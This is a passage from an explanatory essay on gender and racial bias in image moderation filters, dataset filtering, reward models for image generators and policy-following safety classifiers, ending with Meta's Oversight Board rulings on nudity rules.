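To correct this, the team made some of the remaining images count more in training. OpenAI explains the idea with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs. If a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs, two thirds of the remaining pictures show cats. Doubling the training loss for every dog picture has the same effect as including each one twice, which restores the balance.

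In a real dataset nobody knows in advance which groups need more weight, so the team trained another classifier to predict whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset. If it gives a probability of 0.8 for "unfiltered", images of that kind are four times as common in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so the image gets a weight of $0.8/0.2 = 4$. The team kept this classifier simple because a powerful one might have learned to imitate the original filters.

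With the weights, the frequencies of both "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their original values. (OpenAI's post swaps the earlier reductions of 14% and 6% when reporting this result, so it is unclear which word became slightly more common than before.) After further training with the weights, the second copy of GLIDE also behaved much more like the first.

Reweighting can only restore the original proportions, so the bias in the first copy's pictures of chief executives would remain. It also can't bring back deleted images. If a filter removes most pictures of women in swimwear, reweighting can restore the proportion of women by counting other pictures of women more heavily, but the generator still gets few examples of ordinary swimmers.

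For the next version, OpenAI changed what the filters were meant to catch, which reweighting could not have done. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, the company made its broad filters for sexual and violent images less selective and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation. This gave it more training data and reduced the model's bias against generating women. (The card says that OpenAI "lowered the threshold" on the broad filters, but since they then removed fewer images, this would usually be called raising it.)

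### CLIP as a filter for quality

Developers of image datasets also filter for quality, which can change the mix of images even when they aren't trying to remove offensive content. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) examines the second of two filtering steps applied to DataComp's CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. CommonPool's creators first removed content that NSFW classifiers had flagged. They then used CLIP to measure how similar each image was to its caption, and kept the 30% of pairs with the highest similarity.

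Hong and colleagues repeated their analysis on a version of the dataset with 12.8 million pairs, and ran Amazon's face-analysis service on a sample of 100,000 images. About 11,000 showed exactly one face. The service classified 42.1% more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9% more afterwards. They call this "exclusion amplification" because a group that was already smaller also lost a larger share of its images.

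The figures imply that about 28.6% of the men's pictures and 24.8% of the women's passed the filter, a difference of only about 3.8 percentage points. Because the filter discards most of the data, this small difference raised the ratio of men's to women's pictures by about 15% ($28.6/24.8 \approx 1.15$). If a filter kept 95% of the men's pictures and 91.2% of the women's, the same difference would raise the ratio by only 4%.

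Hong and colleagues also grouped the faces by comparing their CLIP embeddings with portraits of people who had reported their own gender. By this method, 847 of 3,070 pictures of men passed and 608 of 2,444 pictures of women, which is a smaller gap. Applying the formula to all these cases gives:

| Filter and images | Men per woman before | Men per woman after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION's NSFW classifier, Conceptual Captions | 1.75 | 2.14 | +22% |
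| LAION's NSFW classifier, COCO | 2.22 | 2.32 | +5% |
| Scraper-trained NSFW network, Conceptual Captions | 1.75 | 1.77 | +1% |
| OpenAI's sexual and violent filters, caption words | not given | not given | +9% |
| DataComp's CLIP filter, Amazon's gender labels | 1.42 | 1.64 | +15% |
| DataComp's CLIP filter, gender by CLIP embedding | 1.26 | 1.39 | +11% |

The CLIP filter changed the ratio more than most of the NSFW filters did, although it was meant only to check whether captions matched their images. It also rejected captions with words such as "gay", "lesbian" and "transgender" much more often than captions with other identity words. Hong and colleagues caution that the groups themselves may not be the cause. For example, pictures of some groups may come from websites with better captions.

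### Explicit material that the filters miss

DataComp's NSFW filtering also let explicit material through. Hong and colleagues looked up the source websites of about 400,000 pairs that had already passed it. An online service classified the websites behind 4,104 of these pairs as NSFW, and 211 of those pairs had sexually explicit captions. At that rate, the full collection would have nearly 7 million such captions. The researchers did not look at the images, so the number of explicit pictures is unknown. CLIP's quality filter later removed all but 11 of the 211 pairs.

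The NSFW tags on LAION's collections have the same weakness. Earlier audits found explicit images, stereotypes and racial slurs in LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million captioned images. In 2023 an investigation found thousands of illegal images of child abuse in the larger LAION-5B, and LAION took the collection down. LAION's classifier had failed to tag some of those images. A developer who deletes every image tagged NSFW may therefore lose many harmless pictures of women and still keep illegal material. Hong and colleagues argue that no neural network can guarantee the removal of such images, and that dataset builders also need other methods.

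### From the training data to the generated people

A shift in the training data matters only if the generator reproduces it. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, tested how closely generators' output follows their training data. They used software to find and label nearly 200 million people in LAION-400M's images. The software labelled about 42% as men and 35% as women, and could not assign the rest to either group.

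For each of more than 2,000 words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "client", the researchers collected the images whose captions contained the word and that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share that showed women. They then asked two early versions of Stable Diffusion for "a picture of a sailor", "a picture of a client" and so on, aiming for 100 usable images per word, and calculated the same share. A straight line fitted to the two sets of shares explained 64% of the variation between words in one version and 63% in the other.

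This is strong evidence that generators learn which people appear with which words. Shared labelling errors could inflate the match, because one of the models that labelled the generated people had also helped train the labeller for LAION-400M. That is probably a small problem, since two people checked 648 of the labels and found no women labelled as men or men labelled as women. A larger uncertainty is that Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, which Girrbach and colleagues only assumed to be similar to LAION-400M.

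The 64% also doesn't predict what a filter would do, because it describes differences between words in one dataset, and a filter changes the dataset. OpenAI tested such a change directly with two copies of GLIDE, but reported the result for only one prompt. Nobody seems to have combined the two methods by training one generator on filtered data and another on unfiltered data, then comparing the share of women in their images across thousands of words.

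### Steering a generator with a reward model

A reward model scores how good a generated picture is, usually for a particular prompt. PickScore learned from website users who typed prompts and chose the better of the resulting images. ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score) learned from annotators who ranked images. Developers use such scores to select training data, train generators further, and pick the best of several pictures.

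They can also use a reward model in much the same way as researchers once used a classifier for activation maximisation. The generator $G$ starts from random noise $\varepsilon$ and a prompt $p$. Its weights stay fixed, and the search looks for the noise that produces the picture with the highest reward $R$:

$$\varepsilon^* = \arg\max_\varepsilon R\big(G(\varepsilon, p),\, p\big)$$

In practice, the search maximises an objective $J$ that combines the reward with a second term:

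$$J(\varepsilon) = \lambda R\big(G(\varepsilon, p),\, p\big) + K(\varepsilon)$$

Each step moves the noise a little way along the gradient of $J$:

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = \varepsilon + \eta\,\nabla J(\varepsilon)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the reward, and $K$ is a regularisation term that constrains the noise. The noise replaces the 4,096 numbers in the 2016 method that Goh borrowed. The main differences are the prompt and a generator that can draw nearly anything.

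Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues used this method in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) to study how reward models change pictures of people. They ran 100 steps at a time on three generators that turn noise into an image in a single pass, so each step sends the gradient back through the generator only once.

Even a slight preference in a reward model can have a large effect when the selection is strict. Suppose 10% of a generator's pictures show someone in revealing clothes. Scores for the other pictures have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and scores for the revealing ones average 0.5 with the same spread. The two groups overlap so much that a revealing picture would lose to an ordinary one more than a third of the time. But if a developer keeps only the top-scoring 1%, about 28% of them will be revealing. (The values are invented, and both sets of scores follow a bell curve.)

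### What PickScore did to pictures of women and men

Abdel Magid and colleagues wrote prompts such as "full body photo of a female person" and combined them with six racial or ethnic groups and 35 situations, most of them ordinary, such as holding a book or eating a pizza. They compared the first image for each prompt with the one at the end of the search. As a control, they included a reward that measured only how much fine detail an image had.

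PickScore increased sexual content more than any other reward in the experiment. On average, the share of images that an NSFW classifier flagged rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The overall rise was 25 points with one of the three generators. In the published examples, people lose clothing during the search or adopt sexualised poses, although neither was requested in the prompt.

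The rise could be larger for women even if PickScore rewards bare skin equally on women and men, because the generator learned from pictures on the web and may produce images of undressed women more readily. The generator is probably not the only cause, since in the control the same generators produced less sexual content with a different reward. PickScore and the generator could still both contribute to the difference.

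It is also unclear from the results why PickScore raised the sexual content. Its users may have chosen sexualised pictures, but the tendency may also come from CLIP, the model PickScore started from, which had already learned from hundreds of millions of web images. ImageReward's annotators rated whether images were harmless before ranking them, but on one of the generators ImageReward still raised the NSFW rate considerably more for women than for men.

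### One NSFW classifier as the judge

The figures of 19 and 7 points come from another NSFW classifier, made by the image company Freepik. It learned from 100,000 images with synthetic labels and sorts pictures into four levels, "neutral", "low", "medium" and "high". Abdel Magid and colleagues counted everything except "neutral" as NSFW, so the rise includes mild cases. If Freepik's classifier flags women too readily, as some other filters do, its bias affects the figures in an experiment about bias in a different learned score.

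Comparing each picture with its own starting point removes part of the problem. A picture of a woman that the classifier wrongly flags both before and after the search adds nothing to the rise in flagged pictures. But the comparison doesn't help if the classifier has a stricter standard for women. Suppose it flags a woman when bare skin covers more than 30% of her body and a man when it covers more than 50%. If the search raises bare skin from 25% to 35% for everyone, the same increase will cause the classifier to newly flag every woman and no man.

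For this reason the paper's second measure is important. A separate program divided each person into body skin, face, clothing and hair, and the researchers calculated

$$\text{skin exposure} = \frac{A_{\text{body}}}{A_{\text{body}} + A_{\text{face}} + A_{\text{clothes}} + A_{\text{hair}}}$$

where each $A$ is an area in pixels. If a person's body skin takes up 20,000 pixels, the face 10,000, the clothes 60,000 and the hair 10,000, the exposure is 0.20. Exchanging a jacket for a sleeveless top might move 15,000 pixels from clothes to skin and raise it to 0.35. The face doesn't count as exposed skin, because otherwise every close-up portrait would look revealing.

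With PickScore, skin exposure rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men, and the NSFW rate rose 2.7 times as much. Measuring skin exposure did not require anyone to judge what is offensive, so the two measures are unlikely to share the same bias. Their agreement makes it likely that using PickScore removed more clothing from women than from men in these experiments.

Exposed skin is an imperfect measure of sexualisation. One of the situations was running on a beach, where a bare-chested man would score high without looking sexual. A fully dressed person in a suggestive pose would score low. The program that separates skin from clothing may also make more mistakes with some clothes or skin tones than others. The best check would have been to have people rate the pictures without knowing which had gone through the search.

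### Reward models that changed people's race

In another experiment, Abdel Magid and colleagues tested whether a reward model would change who appears in a picture when the prompt says nothing about race or gender. They chose 15 occupations and, for each, searched for noise that would turn a neutral prompt, such as "a photo of a doctor", into a picture of, say, a Black woman. They then optimised that noise for a reward model.

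They classified each picture by comparing its CLIP embedding with the average embeddings of portraits of real people who had reported their own race and gender. After the search with ImageReward, 76.1% of the pictures that had first shown a non-White person were classified as White. The share was 89.2% with HPS and 36.2% with CLIP itself as the reward. Pictures that had first shown a White person were nearly always still classified as White. With ImageReward, more than 39% of the pictures that had first shown a woman were classified as male.

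The starting pictures could explain some of this. The researchers had needed up to 400 steps to find noise that produced the intended person, and such noise may be unstable, so that almost any change returns the generator to the kind of doctor it usually draws. This drift would have appeared whether the search moved towards higher or lower rewards. The researchers in effect tested this by also running the search towards lower rewards, and the pictures of Black, Latino and Asian people then mostly kept their race.

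The researchers used CLIP to help find the starting noise and to classify the results, and HPS is a version of CLIP with further training. HPS may therefore have moved pictures further in a direction that CLIP associates with White people than a human viewer would notice. The three percentages are also hard to compare because the researchers gave each reward a different strength, from 0.01 for CLIP to 5 for HPS.

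### Scores for matched pictures

Scoring finished pictures avoids both the search and the generator's preferences. Abdel Magid and colleagues took three existing sets of images in which the people differ mainly in apparent race or gender, while the setting stays much the same. They had five reward models score each picture against prompts such as "a photo of a friendly person" or "a photo of a nurse", and fitted the scores $s$ with

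$$s \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1 \cdot \text{race} + \beta_2 \cdot \text{gender} + \beta_3 \cdot (\text{race} \times \text{gender})$$

They first rescaled the scores so that one unit equalled one standard deviation. If $\beta_2$ were 0.5 for "nurse", for example, the model would score pictures of women half a standard deviation higher than matching pictures of men. If a model scored only quality, every coefficient except $\beta_0$ should be near zero.

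The largest gender gaps came from occupations. Scores tended to be higher for women in jobs that mostly women do in the United States, and for men in jobs that mostly men do. Men still scored higher in a substantial number of jobs with a majority of women, but the reverse never happened.

HPS and ImageReward ranked pictures of White people highest and pictures of Asian people lowest, even for insulting prompts such as "dishonest", so the models were not simply matching people to flattering stereotypes. VQAScore, which uses another model to check whether the image shows what the prompt describes, did match such stereotypes, ranking pictures of White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones.

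Some of the pictures also differed in earrings, facial hair or background, so they were not perfect matches. The ranking still supports the race experiment, because it showed the same preference in HPS and ImageReward without any search. The result for sexual content has no such support. To provide it, researchers would have to score matched pictures of the same people in more and less revealing clothes.

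### How CLIP scores women in different clothes

*Contrastive Language-Vision AI Models Pretrained on Web-Scraped Multimodal Data Exhibit Sexual Objectification* (Wolfe, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tests nine CLIP models on photographs of this kind, taken from a psychology database of ten White women. Each woman posed with neutral, happy, sad and angry expressions, both in a black shirt and in a black bra, with the same framing. In psychology, sexual objectification means treating a person as a body and disregarding traits such as emotions. Wolfe and colleagues therefore asked whether CLIP associates the women less strongly with their emotions when they wear the bra.

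For each photograph $x$, they measured how much closer its embedding was to descriptions that mention the emotion than to descriptions that don't. Call this difference $g(x)$. The effect size is the gap between the average for the clothed photographs and the average for the partly clothed ones, in standard deviations:

$$d = \frac{\text{mean}_{\text{clothed}}\, g(x) - \text{mean}_{\text{partly clothed}}\, g(x)}{\text{standard deviation of } g(x)}$$

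An effect size of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.8 large. Seven of the nine models showed a significant effect for anger, with a maximum of 1.37, and five showed one for sadness, with a maximum of 1.61. A captioning program that uses CLIP used emotion words less than half as often when the women were partly clothed.

CLIP therefore treats the same expression differently depending on the clothes. It's less clear that this is objectification in the psychologists' sense. A bra is unusual in a studio portrait, and an embedding that represents it may hold less information about the face. Other unusual clothing, such as a clown costume, might have the same effect. The database has no men, so the experiment can't show whether CLIP would also detect emotions less well in a bare-chested man.

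In another experiment, Wolfe and colleagues did compare women and men. They collected 20 pictures each of female and male scientists, doctors and chief executives from Google Images, leaving out any that were sexually suggestive. Relative to descriptions of the job, CLIP placed the women's pictures significantly closer to descriptions of sex than the men's in eight of nine models for business, seven for medicine and three for science. The largest effect ($d$) was 1.20. Because $d$ measures only the difference between two groups, this doesn't mean that CLIP would label a female doctor as sexual content. With 20 pictures per group, a few unusual ones could also have influenced the result.

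These associations could affect generators by several routes. HPS and PickScore started from CLIP, LAION used CLIP to choose training images, and Stable Diffusion uses CLIP's text network to interpret prompts. But no one has traced a particular sexualised picture back to these associations, and Wolfe and colleagues did not test whether CLIP scores revealing pictures higher overall, which is what matters for steering.

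### Human ratings of generated pictures

Researchers can use human ratings instead of another classifier to measure sexualisation. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues asked 60 women in the UK, aged 20 to 35, to rate 1,200 generated pictures of men, women and non-binary people. Three participants rated each picture on a scale from 1 ("SFW") to 6 ("NSFW"). The prompts described people's appearance, and some included traits often considered unattractive, such as a hooked nose. None of the prompts asked for sexual content.

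About 22% of the ratings were in the upper half of the scale. Dinkar and colleagues summarise this as 22% of images with "explicit content", but the question also covered pictures that were sexualised but not explicit. Agreement between the raters was 0.568, where 1 would be perfect, which is much higher than in DIVE, which was weighted towards disputed pictures. Human raters also found a good deal of sexual content in pictures made from ordinary prompts, even without a search using a reward model.

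Half of the pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and half from F-Lite, a generator from Freepik whose 80 million training images were all labelled "safe for work". The study found no significant difference in how sexualised people considered the two generators' pictures. F-Lite's labels may have been poor, or a generator may be able to produce sexualised pictures after training on images that are each acceptable. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering.

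Newer versions of a generator aren't necessarily more neutral. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* compared faces from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5, using CLIP to measure how close they were to faces generated with the word "attractive" and with "unattractive". When the prompt used neither word, the faces from 2.1 were closer to the unattractive ones. In 3.5, women's faces had moved closer to the attractive ones, but men's had not. The developers reported that they selected training data better for 3.5, but they also changed much else, so the cause of the shift is unknown.

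Dinkar and colleagues reported that pictures of women from neutral prompts received the lowest NSFW ratings, and that negative descriptions led to more sexualised pictures of everyone. They may have the direction of these differences backwards. In the paper's table of differences, women from neutral prompts are the second group in each comparison, and the differences are positive. Statsmodels, the software the paper names, subtracts the first group's average from the second's. If the table follows that convention, women from neutral prompts were rated the most sexualised, about half a point above women with negative descriptions.

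Another result supports the same conclusion. The researchers interpreted their table as showing that women with flattering descriptions looked more "exaggeratedly ugly" than women with neutral ones, which surprised them. If the signs are reversed, the women with flattering descriptions looked less ugly, as one would expect. The average rating for each group would show which interpretation is right.

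## What changing the labels, the context or the threshold can fix

A developer whose filter flags too many acceptable pictures can retrain it on different labels, give it context beyond the image, write the rule out as text, or move the threshold. Researchers have tested most of these remedies, but they first had to decide which pictures a good filter would flag, and they did not all use the same standard.

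### Retraining filters on art

Nude art is a hard test for a filter because the bodies can be as bare as in pornography. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tried three filters on it: a version of Yahoo's open_nsfw, the dating app Bumble's Private Detector, and the nudity detector NudeNet. Yahoo's model apparently labelled NudeNet's first 160,000 training images.

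The campaign group Don't Delete Art supplied 143 works by almost 80 contemporary artists. All showed nudity, and online services, mostly Instagram and Facebook, had removed them between 2016 and 2023. The online collection WikiArt provided 3,173 nudes, with about four times as many of women as of men. For comparison, the researchers took 3,043 images from 15 pornographic subreddits. They counted every artwork as acceptable and every Reddit image as pornography.

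| Filter | Censored art flagged | WikiArt nudes flagged | Pornography missed | Censored art flagged after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 34.7% | 8.0% | 4.2% | 35.7% |
| open_nsfw | 47.9% | 35.8% | 5.3% | 42.1% |
| Private Detector | 21.5% | 7.4% | 27.8% | 42.1% |

Private Detector flagged the least art, but it also missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it was mainly more lenient. The flagging rates for censored art are probably higher than they would be for contemporary art in general, because every work in that set had already been taken down.

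The WikiArt results also show how often each filter flagged nudes of women and of men from different periods:

| Period | NudeNet, women / men | open_nsfw, women / men | Private Detector, women / men |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 8.3% / 5.5% | 35.0% / 35.7% | 7.7% / 4.5% |
| Before 1800 | 10.3% / 8.0% | 50.8% / 42.0% | 9.7% / 7.3% |
| 1800–1850 | 13.4% / 9.8% | 45.5% / 55.7% | 6.2% / 3.3% |
| 1850–1900 | 11.8% / 8.4% | 38.9% / 44.3% | 9.7% / 6.1% |
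| 1900–1950 | 7.8% / 3.5% | 36.9% / 34.0% | 8.1% / 2.5% |
| 1950–2000 | 4.9% / 4.2% | 29.8% / 31.0% | 5.6% / 5.6% |
| 2000–2023 | 7.9% / 1.0% | 20.6% / 17.9% | 5.6% / 2.1% |

NudeNet and Private Detector flagged women significantly more often than men. Yahoo's filter, open_nsfw, flagged both at almost equal rates overall and flagged men more often in nineteenth-century works. But all the works were nudes, so the result doesn't show how open_nsfw treats clothed women, and the large gender gaps in other filters were found in everyday photographs. Style mattered too. All three filters flagged 11 of the 53 works by the painter Zinaida Serebriakova, but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani.

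Riccio and colleagues then retrained the filters on most of the WikiArt and Reddit images. All three filters correctly classified more than 95% of the images held back from those sources. On the censored art, open_nsfw improved somewhat, NudeNet got slightly worse and Private Detector flagged almost twice as many images as before.

The filters may have learned to tell paintings from photographs rather than art from pornography. WikiArt's nudes are probably mostly paintings, while the pornography came from recent Reddit posts and was probably nearly all photographs. A filter that had learned this distinction would do very well on more images from the same two sources but badly on the censored art, 67% of which is photographs or photorealistic drawings. As in the invented training set of 1,000 images, the choice of examples was misleading even though the labels were correct.

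### Comparing pictures with descriptions

Riccio and colleagues inferred from the failure of retraining that visual information alone might not be enough to separate art from pornography. They then used CLIP to compare each picture with ten phrases they had written, five for pornography, such as "Obscene Nudity", and five for art, such as "Fine Art Nudity". The closer CLIP placed a phrase to the picture, the more it counted towards the decision.

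With all ten phrases, this method flagged 15.3% of the censored art and 2.1% of the WikiArt nudes, and missed 17.2% of the pornography. It beat Private Detector on all three measures. It flagged far less art than NudeNet and open_nsfw, but missed three to four times as much pornography. Part of the difference in flagged art might disappear if the researchers raised the thresholds of those two filters until they missed as much pornography as this method.

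The method combines images with text, but the phrases are the same for every picture, and CLIP doesn't receive context such as the caption, the artist's name or the page where the picture appeared. The improvement suggests that the pixels hold more of the difference than retraining captured. When the researchers looked at the pornography that CLIP had passed, they found mostly women in refined poses and careful lighting, so the method may partly reward a polished style. The experiment didn't test a filter that had such context.

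### Letting users choose the categories

Qu and colleagues built UnsafeBench to compare filters on more than nudity. They took 11 categories from OpenAI's rules for DALL·E, including sexual, violent and hateful images, and used 158 keywords to search LAION-5B and a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Two of the researchers labelled each image independently, and a third labelled the images they disagreed on. The team discarded 2,786 images as unclear, leaving 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe. Agreement between the labellers was only moderate (0.47), although all three worked from the same written definitions.

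They scored each filter by a measure called F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{caught}}{2 \times \text{caught} + \text{missed} + \text{wrongly flagged}}$$

A perfect filter has an F1 score of 1. On sexual images, NudeNet scored 0.624, LAION's classifier 0.738, Stable Diffusion's filter 0.785 and GPT-4V, a general model from OpenAI, 0.847. No filter scored above 0.533 on hateful images. LAION's and Stable Diffusion's filters have similar scores, but LAION's had by far the larger gender gap in the audit of false positives. An F1 score that combines all genders doesn't measure this gap.

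Unlike Riccio and colleagues, Qu and colleagues counted nudity in an artistic style as unsafe, so a filter that passes all painted nudes would do well in Riccio's study and badly in Qu's. When Qu and colleagues redrew unsafe photographs in the style of oil paintings, three filters missed more of them as the style became stronger. They acknowledged that whether such pictures remain unsafe is an open question.

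Qu and colleagues' model, PerspectiveVision, lets users choose which of the 11 categories count as unsafe. During training, they sometimes left an unsafe image's category out of the instructions and changed its label to "safe", to teach the model to check the list. The model scored 0.844 on UnsafeBench's test images and averaged 0.836 on five other collections, where GPT-4V averaged about the same (0.830). These scores measure overall accuracy, not how reliably the model applies a user's choice of categories.

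Such a choice also applies only to whole categories. A museum that wants to allow nudes but not pornography can't do that by switching "sexual" on or off, because the dispute is about which images count as sexual.

### Writing the rule as text

A vision-language model takes an image and a text and answers in words. A developer can put the classification rule in the text and change it later without retraining the model. LlavaGuard, for example, takes a policy that describes what is forbidden and allowed in each of nine categories, and returns a rating, a category and a reason.

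To test whether the model follows a changed policy, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *LlavaGuard*, took images that broke a rule and declared that rule suspended, so that the right answer became "safe". They combined the share of these exceptions a model got right, $E$, with its balanced accuracy, $A$, which gives equal weight to safe and unsafe images:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2EA}{E + A}$$

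The larger LlavaGuard model had an accuracy of 90.84% and a score of 89.85%, so it got about 89% of the exceptions right. ImageGuard, another safety model, got only about 17% right. But Llama Guard 3, which called nearly every image safe, must have got all of them right to reach its score of 66.92% with an accuracy of 50.28%. Because the test changes answers only from "unsafe" to "safe", it can't distinguish a model that applies the exceptions from one that calls most images safe anyway.

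*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models change their decision about an image when the policy changes. It paired 265 images with 28 policies and gave credit only when a model blocked an image under a policy that forbids it and passed it under one that allows it. A model that always gives the same answer for an image scores 0. Llama Guard 4 scored 1.6 out of 100, and ShieldGemma 2, Google's image safety model, scored 4.5. Among general models, GPT-5.4 scored 45.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.6, and newer ones may do better. The paper's own model scored 72.1 after training on matched pairs of policies.

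In Piao, Yan and colleagues' *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026), which applied five policies to the same images, models also tended to follow their earlier training rather than the policy they were given. The most permissive policy allowed every image, but LlavaGuard's larger model still flagged about half of them and ShieldGemma 2 about 55%. A general model fine-tuned on that policy went on to allow every image under the other four policies too.

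The policy text given to a model has some effect on what it flags. In *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), the ShieldGemma Team gave LlavaGuard Google's narrower policy, and the share of its sexual-image flags that were correct rose from 47.6% to 67.2%. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), Majumdar, Paul and colleagues gave general models the moderation policy of the social network Bluesky. With only short definitions, the models flagged far more posts than human reviewers did. Adding detailed rules and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags.

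Developers of specialised safety models report progress too. *SingGuard* (2026) reports 74% accuracy at following changed policies, compared with 65% for a general model. *Shieldstral* (2026) reports that its model generalises to policies not used in training. But when Majumdar and colleagues gave Shieldstral Bluesky's policy, it flagged 34% of randomly chosen posts, whereas human reviewers had judged only 2.7% harmful.

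Even with a written policy, a classifier needs labelled examples, so a person or a model has to apply the policy to the training images. The ShieldGemma Team used another model, Gemini 2 Flash, for this. The team also relabelled part of UnsafeBench by its own policies and counted far fewer images as unsafe than Qu and colleagues had.

### When the written rule is unequal

Some of the policies in these tests have the same double standard as Tumblr's ban on adult content. Song and colleagues wrote seven policies on nudity, for settings from family websites to creative communities. All seven refer to the same item covering exposed genitals, the anus and "female nipples". Three also explicitly allow a man's bare chest.

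Detailed wording can also be inconsistent. Song and colleagues' policy for social media allows medical and educational content, but the formula that produces the correct answers exempts exposed nipples only in art, cultural customs and sport. A model that followed the policy and allowed a photograph of a breast examination could therefore be marked wrong.

The rules that made Majumdar and colleagues' models more accurate may also have distinguished between women's and men's nipples. Bluesky doesn't publish its moderators' instructions, so the researchers used the rules of Hive, whose filter Bluesky runs. Hive's documentation mentions only women's nipples.

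Nobody seems to have published separate false positive rates for women and men for a model that follows written policies. Helff and colleagues and Majumdar and colleagues both left bias to future work. A researcher could run such a model twice on the photographs from the audit of three filters, once with a rule about "female nipples" and once with a rule about anyone's nipples. If the gap between the rates for women and men disappeared under the second rule, it would have come from the wording. If it remained, that would point to the model's training or to differences between the photographs.

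### Moving the threshold

Changing the threshold is the easiest remedy, but it trades missed posts against wrongly flagged ones. Results from Bluesky illustrate this trade-off, although the systems compared there differ in more than their thresholds. Of 1,000 random posts, 27 were harmful. According to Majumdar and colleagues' figures, Bluesky's existing system caught about 3 of them and wrongly flagged none, while the best model, Gemini 3.5, caught about 18 and wrongly flagged about 15. Gemini's F1 score was 0.60, against 0.22 for Bluesky's system, but F1 weights missed and wrongly flagged posts equally. Someone who thinks a wrongful removal is much worse than a missed post could reasonably prefer the existing system.

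With groups, the choice gets harder. Suppose a filter judges 1,000 acceptable and 100 offensive pictures of women, and the same numbers of men (all values are invented):

| Threshold | Women: acceptable flagged | Women: offensive missed | Men: acceptable flagged | Men: offensive missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 300 | 2 | 100 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 160 | 4 | 40 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 8 | 20 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 15 | 5 | 45 |

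If the threshold is raised for everyone from 0.5 to 0.9, the filter wrongly flags 120 fewer acceptable pictures of women, but it misses 60 offensive pictures in total instead of 19. The difference between the number of wrongly flagged pictures of women and of men shrinks from 120 to 35, while the ratio grows from 4 to 8. Whether a report can truthfully say that the gender gap narrowed or that it doubled therefore depends on which measure it uses.

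Separate thresholds would remove the gap. At 0.9 for women and 0.5 for men, the filter wrongly flags 40 acceptable pictures and misses 15 offensive ones in each group. At 0.7 for women and 0.2 for men, it wrongly flags 100 and misses 8 in each group. Both pairs make the errors equal, so equality alone isn't enough to choose between them. Compared with a shared threshold of 0.7, the second pair changes nothing for women and wrongly flags 80 more acceptable pictures for men.

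This works only because the filter in this invented example separates offensive from acceptable pictures equally well in both groups. If it missed 30 offensive pictures of women at a threshold of 0.9, making false positives equal would leave twice as many misses for women as for the other group. Usually no choice of thresholds could then make both the false-positive rate and the miss rate equal across the groups, and the developer would have to improve the filter itself.

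Separate thresholds also require guessing the gender of everyone in a picture, and the guess will sometimes be wrong. It is also unclear which threshold should apply to a picture of a woman and a man together or to a non-binary person. Critics can also object in principle that if a score of 0.8 means an 80% chance that a picture is offensive, whoever is in it, separate thresholds treat equally risky pictures differently. Supporters can reply that scores are rarely that accurate outside the training set, and that women have done nothing to deserve a higher risk of having their harmless pictures removed.

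### One strict rule or many exceptions

The simplest rule is to ban all nudity. Filters can't reliably tell an adult from a teenager or know whether someone agreed to be photographed, so any exception for art or education can also let abusive images through. A strict rule is also easier to apply to millions of pictures. Majumdar and colleagues counted more than 26,000 words in Meta's moderation policies. Two of those researchers judged which of two models had made the better decision on disputed posts, and their agreement was only 0.27. People would probably agree more often on whether a nipple is visible than on whether a picture is art.

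A strict rule mainly harms people whose pictures are neither pornographic nor abusive, including artists, patients looking for medical information and women who post photographs of themselves breastfeeding. Exceptions help only the people the rule's writer thought of. None of the ten features that Song and colleagues use to judge nudity concerns breastfeeding, so their social media policy would block such a photograph if a nipple were visible, unless someone classed it as art or a cultural custom.

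Meta's Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's moderation decisions, has repeatedly dealt with this problem. On 17 January 2023, according to Global Freedom of Expression's *The Case of Gender identity and nudity* (2024), it decided a case about two Instagram posts by an American couple who are transgender and non-binary. The Board describes both posts as showing the couple bare-chested. Meta had removed them but later acknowledged the mistake. The Board objected to both the removals and the rule. It found that Meta's policy assumed a binary view of gender, which left it unclear how the rules applied to intersex, non-binary and transgender people (W24, 2023). It recommended clear criteria that don't discriminate by sex or gender identity, after an assessment of their effect on human rights.

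Meta had to accept the ruling on the two posts but not the recommendation. According to Gizmodo, Meta had by then fully complied with about 40 of the more than 130 recommendations the Oversight Board had made. The Board reviewed the same policy again more than two years later, in *Images of Partially Nude Indigenous Women* (2025). It overturned Meta in three of the four cases and found that the policy affected certain users disproportionately.

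A rule can meet the Board's demand for equal treatment by either allowing everyone's bare chest or banning everyone's. A ban would be simple to enforce, but it would remove photographs of men at the beach, which few people consider offensive, and would still block pictures of breastfeeding.
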